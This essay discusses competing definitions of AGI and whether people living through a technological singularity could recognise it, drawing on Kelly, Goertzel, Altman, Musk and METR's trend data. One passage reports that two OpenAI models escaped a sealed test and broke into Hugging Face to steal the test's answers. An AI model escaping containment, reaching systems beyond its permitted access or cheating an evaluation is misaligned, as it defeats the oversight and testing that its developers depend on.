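| OpenAI's charter | Highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work |
| Huang, earlier in 2026 | An agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars |
| ARC Prize | A system that can learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person |
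| Goertzel | A system that generalises beyond its training about as well as people do |
| Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage | Success at eight or more of ten very different tasks |

A model that replaced people in 95 per cent of jobs after training for each one could satisfy OpenAI's charter and still fail Goertzel's test, so part of the dispute is about what "AGI" means. Huang's earlier definition is the easiest to meet. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building a company like Nvidia at zero.

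Earlier in 2026 Brockman said OpenAI was 70 to 80 per cent of the way to AGI and expected to reach it within a couple of years. He said AGI's abilities would still be uneven, but it would handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. His case for scale is that better pretraining makes every later stage easier, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes while it learns from trial and error. The outcome of Goertzel's 2023 prediction about reasoning is evidence for this view. So are the results on AutomationBench, a test of computer work, on which Astra scored 41.4 per cent and its predecessor 18.1, according to Goldstuck in *AI is now superior to humans*. However, the two models tied on the broader index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

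The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers have proposed over the decades, but stressed that no test is generally accepted. Besides its high score in mathematics, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, which sets professional tasks in real software. For Turing's imitation game the society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had tried Astra on some of the other tests. The society also warned against adding up the abilities of different systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which still faced independent scrutiny. But OpenAI said that a stronger internal model had produced the proof and that Astra had formalised and verified it.

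Goertzel leads the AGI Society, so he is not a neutral judge of whether his rivals have reached his goal. But others without his stake reached similar conclusions. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and goals and the real world doesn't. The computer scientist Toby Walsh said in ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 measures one part of general intelligence and that there may never be a single test for all of it.

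Some critics are much more sceptical of language models than Goertzel is. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, called them an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Gary Marcus told Axios that language models lacked models of the world and would probably never bring the revolution their makers promised (*Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI*, 2025). Nine months later he praised the world models of OpenAI's Astra, though he still expected it to have trouble with open-ended tasks. According to Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, he thought Astra might meet one or two of his ten criteria.

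Goertzel puts himself between the two camps. He thinks most AGI researchers expect language models to be part of the answer and disagree about whether they will make up 80 per cent of the system or 20. That is a much smaller dispute than the one between Brockman and LeCun. It may also become difficult to say which side was right as companies add more memory and checking tools. The clearest available test is probably the one in Goertzel's 2023 paper, which is based on what coordinates the whole system. In current systems, the language model still does that.

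### Whether new proofs answer the charge of weak creativity

Goertzel told Shapira that language models are derivative and recombine their material "in a shallow way". The AI proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and other famous conjectures in autumn 2026 are hard to reconcile with that claim. Mathematicians had been rearranging published proofs for decades, and no shallow rearrangement had settled these questions.

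Proof checkers can only reject bad attempts. If each of 100 steps offered ten choices, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ possible proofs, far too many to try, so something has to propose good steps. This weakens one possible defence of Goertzel's case, that the checkers did the hard part. In the Riemann case, some of the good steps may have come from Levent Alpoge, the mathematician who worked with Claude, so it is a less clean test of the model than a proof without human help would be.

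Goertzel has a better defence if he means inventing new concepts and questions, because people had already posed these problems and agreed on what would count as an answer. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory in the nineteenth century, introduced infinite numbers of different sizes, and no checker could have determined whether that was worth doing. This standard is more demanding than the one Goertzel applied in 2023, when his examples of missing creativity included dull poems and a feeble advertisement for Toronto. An AI that opened up a field mathematicians then chose to work in would be stronger evidence against him than another proof.

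## Whether people living through a singularity could recognise it

In 2026, Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the singularity had begun. Kelly had argued in 2006, in the same Technium essay where he objected to exponential curves, that nobody could recognise a singularity while it was happening. If he is right, the opinions of the people closest to the technology cannot settle whether one has begun.

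### Kelly's argument from hindsight

Kelly compared people living through a singularity to neurons in a forming brain. The neurons gather into networks until there is a mind, but at the level of a single neuron the process is slow and smooth, and only something at the level of the mind can perceive what has appeared. Kelly thought people were similarly unable to perceive whatever computers and the web were making of civilisation. He accepted that they would notice things speeding up, but thought the speed would hide the real change, "a change in the rules of the game". He expected life to seem ordinary for the next hundred years.

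Kelly's main example is language. He retold a friend's story about cavemen around a campfire 100,000 years ago. One suddenly notices that they are using words, and another suspects he has been drinking. When Kelly republished the essay in 2026, he added, "This scenario could never happen". The investor Esther Dyson gave him a second example, waking up. Dreamers don't know that they could wake, and they understand what happened only afterwards.

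In his 2008 post on thinkism, also in The Technium, Kelly turned the argument into a forecast. People would get AI and wonder why the singularity never came. Later they would realise that it had already happened, without the personal nanotechnology, brain upgrades and immortality they had expected. It would have brought other benefits that nobody foresaw and that took a long time to appreciate.

In his note on the republished essay, Kelly calls the singularity "an ongoing illusion" that never comes, but he also allows that the turning point may already have passed. These claims are hard to reconcile, but he probably means that a deep change is real, though not as the sudden event people expect.

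### Whether people noticed earlier transitions

Kelly's claim can be tested against earlier transitions, though not yet against the present one. If people correctly identified a deep change while it was happening, that would be evidence against his claim.

The Industrial Revolution partly supports Kelly. According to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), only a few leading intellectuals of the late eighteenth century saw how important technology would become, and ordinary people began to see it as a major force only from about the 1860s. Benjamin Franklin was one of those few. He watched early balloons and realised at once that air power would transform war, though he wrongly hoped it would convince kings that war was folly. Kelly's rule holds for most people in this case, but his argument requires it to hold for everyone.

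The atomic bomb is a harder case for Kelly's view that people living through a singularity would not recognise it. Newspapers were writing about a new age within days of Hiroshima, and historians still date the atomic age from August 1945. Kelly could answer that a weapon is not what he means by a new level of organisation.

In Nicaragua, deaf children who met in new schools from the late 1970s created a sign language. Linguists began to study it in 1986, while younger children were still making its grammar more complex. They could recognise it as a new language because they knew others to compare it with. A caveman living through the emergence of speech may have failed to recognise it because he had nothing to compare it with. People in 2026 do have a comparison, because they remember working without AI. Their transition is also much faster than the emergence of language, which probably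 took so many generations that nobody lived through much of it.

Dyson's example has exceptions too, since some people know they are dreaming. In sleep laboratories, such dreamers have signalled to researchers with eye movements agreed in advance. Neurons perceive nothing at any level, whereas people count and measure the systems they belong to.

Kelly also puts a lot of trust in hindsight. The statistician Cosma Shalizi argued in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution and was over by the end of 1918. The writer Katherine Dee thinks it happened more recently, and mentioned that she was typing on an iPhone while looking at 3D images of her unborn children. She did roughly what Kelly predicted in 2008. deBoer replied in *We Are (Still) Living in the Long Boring* that the great change in daily life came between about 1870 and 1970.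 All three were looking back at much the same history, and they would probably agree more if a singularity were obvious in hindsight.

### The declarations of 2026

| Date in 2026 | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Early January | Musk | "We have entered" the singularity |
| 31 January | Musk | These are its "very early stages" |
| 29 April | Altman | 1 January is a "reasonable enough guess" for its start |
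| May | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind | People are standing in its "foothills" |
| 25 July | Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| November | Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief | "Superintelligence is arriving" |

Musk made the first statement on a podcast as his AI company, xAI, closed a $20 billion funding round (LaPresse, 2026). The second was his reaction to Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post to one another. Ma cautioned in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk* (2026) that people may have written or prompted some of Moltbook's most sensational posts. Musk had predicted AGI by 2025 and moved the date to 2026 when that prediction failed (Electrek, 2026).

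The date Altman accepted in April for the start of the singularity came from his interviewer, Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe. In *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), Collison said Stripe had "arbitrarily" decided that the singularity began on 1 January. He had some evidence, since several of Stripe's business measures had started to climb faster around then. Altman said he wouldn't fight it. Yet his essay "The Gentle Singularity" had already placed humanity past the event horizon in June 2025, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI has entered the singularity* points out. Altman doesn't claim to be good at finding tipping points, and he told Collison he couldn't explain why GPT-3.5, rather than the model before or after it, convinced most people that AI would change the world.

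A declaration that the singularity has begun is evidence only to the extent that the speaker would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose an executive with a product to sell has a 90 per cent chance of announcing the singularity if it has begun and a 60 per cent chance if it hasn't. The announcement then multiplies the odds that the singularity has begun by only 1.5. If the figures for a cautious outsider were 50 and 5 per cent, the outsider's announcement would multiply the odds by ten. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, traces similar remarks by Musk back to 2017, which puts Musk nearer the first case.

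The lecture Clark printed in *Import AI 458* is better testimony because it describes things he saw. He went on paternity leave from Anthropic in November 2025. When he came back in late February, some colleagues had stopped writing code and spent their time managing and checking Claude's. He too has a stake in AI's success, but he also said, against that interest, that it would probably be good to slow the technology down if there were an elegant way to do it.

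While on leave, Clark had been trying the new model at home and knew it was good, but he didn't grasp how much it had changed the company until he returned. This fits Kelly's idea that a transition looks smooth to those inside it, although Clark needed only about three months of hindsight to see the change.

Altman described something similar at OpenAI. Staff there used GPT-4 for about eight months before its release and were convinced that it was dramatically better than anything before it. They had noticed a real change, but almost nobody outside the company knew about the model, so they had no outsider to check with. They sometimes wondered whether they were suffering from "collective psychosis".

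Mathematicians and computer scientists had less to gain from announcing a change. In November a complexity theorist wrote on the blog Computational Complexity (2026) that he had failed to imagine that within five years AI would find his proofs rather than just fill in their details. When Aaronson wrote about AI's mathematical breakthroughs, some commenters called him a shill for the AI companies and denied that AI had solved any important problem. This is fairly close to the campfire scene that Kelly says could never happen, and the person who noticed the change was right, at least about the proofs.

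### How the word has changed

Whether Altman is right depends on what he means by the singularity. In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, Zahn (2026) took him to mean that AI can now improve itself. But Altman also expects a gradual change. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains that people would stay in control during this change and daily life would still seem normal. That is a much weaker claim than Good's intelligence explosion.

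| Meaning | What people would observe | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: machines out-design people | AI develops its own successor with little human help | Not reached |
| Vinge: the future becomes hard to foresee | Specialists can't predict results in their own fields | Partly true of mathematics |
| Kurzweil: people merge with machines | Brain implants that make people much smarter | Not reached |
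| Loss of control | Systems that nobody can shut down | Not reached |
| Altman: gradual transformation | Remarkable new abilities that soon seem routine | Already true |

Marcus considered most of these meanings and thought AI met none of them. He complained that none of the executives had defined the word. Tom's Hardware noted that neither Altman nor Hassabis had named a threshold that would settle the question. The complaint is fair, because under the gradual meaning every new ability confirms the claim, and it is hard to think of anything that would refute it.

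Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, judge Altman's claim by the older meaning of the term. Days before he spoke, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a sealed test and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. Riemer and Peter point out that the models learned nothing from the break-in, because their weights are frozen, and that people would have to start any further training. They are right that this falls short of Good's machine, but Good's argument doesn't require a model to edit its own weights, and a model that designed and ran the training of a better one would be enough.

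Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) similarly reported that in August people still chose the research goals, checked the results and oversaw the computers. Clark doesn't claim otherwise. He spoke of "living through the singularity" in May 2026, but in the same lecture he predicted that AI would design its own successors by December 2028.

Altman has a better case if "singularity" is used in Vinge's sense. The theorist on the Computational Complexity blog has given up predicting what AI will prove next. But he still predicts that it won't settle P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field, without new techniques from people, so the future isn't entirely unpredictable to him.

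This drift in meaning began before the executives used the word. In 2002, Yudkowsky complained about Kurzweil's use of it, and in 2007 he sorted its users into three schools: one interested in accelerating change, one in an unpredictable future, and one in an intelligence explosion.

Altman's version is also close to Kelly's, since both describe a transformation that feels ordinary to the people in it. Zvi Mowshowitz explains that feeling more simply in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*. He says that people who claim to be used to new AI systems mostly ignore them, because they are busy and deal with life fifteen minutes at a time. This inattention is common, but anyone can overcome it by looking at the systems.

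### Whether a speed-up would show at the time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom agrees with Kelly that people may not notice when they cross into a singularity. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* he compares the crossing to gliding over the event horizon of a black hole, when "everything still seems the same as before". But people can sometimes measure a change they don't feel. A traveller who knew the mass of the black hole, for example, could calculate when the crossing would come.

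How soon they could measure it depends on its size. Suppose AI's performance doubles every D months and progress then becomes r times faster. After t months performance exceeds the old trend by a factor of 2^((r − 1)t/D). If a measurement might be too high by a factor of g, the difference becomes clear after about

t = D·log₂(g)/(r − 1)

In METR's original trend, task length doubles every seven months, so D is seven months. METR estimated the task length for Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, but the true value could be as low as 5 hours, so g is about 12/5, or 2.4.

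| Progress becomes | Time until one measurement shows it |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times faster | 29 months |
| 2 times faster | 9 months |
| 4 times faster | 3 months |
| 10 times faster | 1 month |

These figures are rough. Combining several measurements would shorten the wait, and gaps between new models would lengthen it. Still, a mild speed-up could go unnoticed for years, while one fast enough to count as an intelligence explosion would show up almost at once, as long as the tests didn't become too easy.

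The record so far fits this. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR suspected a speed-up in 2024 but had only six data points. A later update confirmed it. The doubling of pace at Anthropic began around October 2025, and METR published its estimate 13 months later. Shapira soon discussed it on a podcast, in *Jensen Huang Resigns, RSI Coming in 2027*. A year is a long delay for a government that wants to react, but it is far shorter than the delay Kelly had in mind.

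The causes of an acceleration take longer to establish than the acceleration itself. The one that Epoch AI found came at about the time when companies began to use more reinforcement learning, give models more computing power to answer with and have them write out their reasoning. All of this happened within a few months, so even in hindsight it is hard to say which change mattered most.

Kelly could accept all these measurements, because he always said that things would speed up, but he would say that the change in the rules remains hidden. Whether it does depends on which rules he means. If the new rule is that machines direct AI research, a company could see it in its own records of who sets the goals and checks the work. If he means something that nobody can describe beforehand, his claim is too vague for any observation made at the time to count against it.

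For the same reason, the declarations neither confirm nor refute Kelly. If a singularity is under way, Altman noticed it from inside and Kelly is wrong. If it isn't, Altman has fallen for the illusion Kelly described, except that Kelly's singularity always seems about to happen and Altman says his has started. Someone who announces the singularity every year will eventually be right, so even a correct declaration may not show that the speaker recognised anything.

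### Heaven, extinction and protopia

Kelly restated his argument to the historian Nils Gilman in September 2026, the week an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that the industry was gambling with people's lives. Gilman (2026), in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition*, reports that Kelly again used the example of language. Kelly also dismissed as silly the stories in which AI either makes everyone immortal or kills everyone, with "nothing in between".

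This is reasonable as a comment on popular stories, but less convincing as a reply to people who estimate probabilities. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction this decade above 10 per cent. That leaves up to 90 per cent for everything else, including the middling outcomes that Kelly prefers. The figure may be badly wrong, but Kelly would need evidence about the risk to show that.

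Kelly's alternative is "protopia", a world that gets better slowly and unevenly and acquires new problems at every step. He doesn't believe in a final state without problems, and told Gilman that paradise would bore him. The figures deBoer gives for infant mortality show how much slow improvement can achieve. In 1900 about 100 of every 1,000 American babies died before their first birthday, and by 1970 about 20 did. That is an average fall of roughly 2.3 per cent a year, too small for most parents to notice.

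Steady improvement doesn't rule out a catastrophe, however. If each year carried a 1 per cent chance of an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of one within a century would be 63 per cent, even if life improved in every other year. Protopia describes a likely path for a civilisation that survives, but the people Kelly criticises worry about whether ours will survive.

Kelly compared the singularity to the Rapture in 2006. Some Christians expect Jesus to return soon and lift believers straight into immortality, and Kelly thought the hope for a technological singularity was almost identical. Gilman extends the comparison using the ideas of Eric Voegelin, a political philosopher who saw Marxism and fascism as attempts to "immanentize the eschaton", or bring about the end of history in this world by human effort. Gilman sees the same pattern in Silicon Valley, where a small group believes it is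 overseeing a technical process that will soon deliver the last judgement. He thinks this belief flatters the executives by casting them as prophets.

The comparison may well explain why these ideas attract people, but it can't show that the ideas are false. Marxist forecasts failed because events went differently, not because they resembled religion. Kelly's own view also resembles religious belief. He is a Christian, and the belief that no earthly society will ever be perfect is at least as old as the hope for the Rapture.

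Palladium discusses the parallel with earlier Christian movements and says that each prediction of doom should be judged on its own reasoning. It adds that popular fears of a technological apocalypse did not appear during the Industrial Revolution, when most Europeans were religious and machines were advancing fast. Religious habits of thought are therefore not enough to produce such fears. Palladium also notes that civilisation has survived every predicted catastrophe so far, but this is weak comfort, because nobody would be left to make that observation if it hadn't.

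The likeness to religion does matter for testimony. If people are inclined to believe in a coming transformation whatever the evidence, their belief is a weaker sign that one is coming, as is an announcement from Musk. This is a reason to give less weight to Altman's sense that "this is the moment" and to the dread of some of Anthropic's staff, but not to a proof that a computer has checked.
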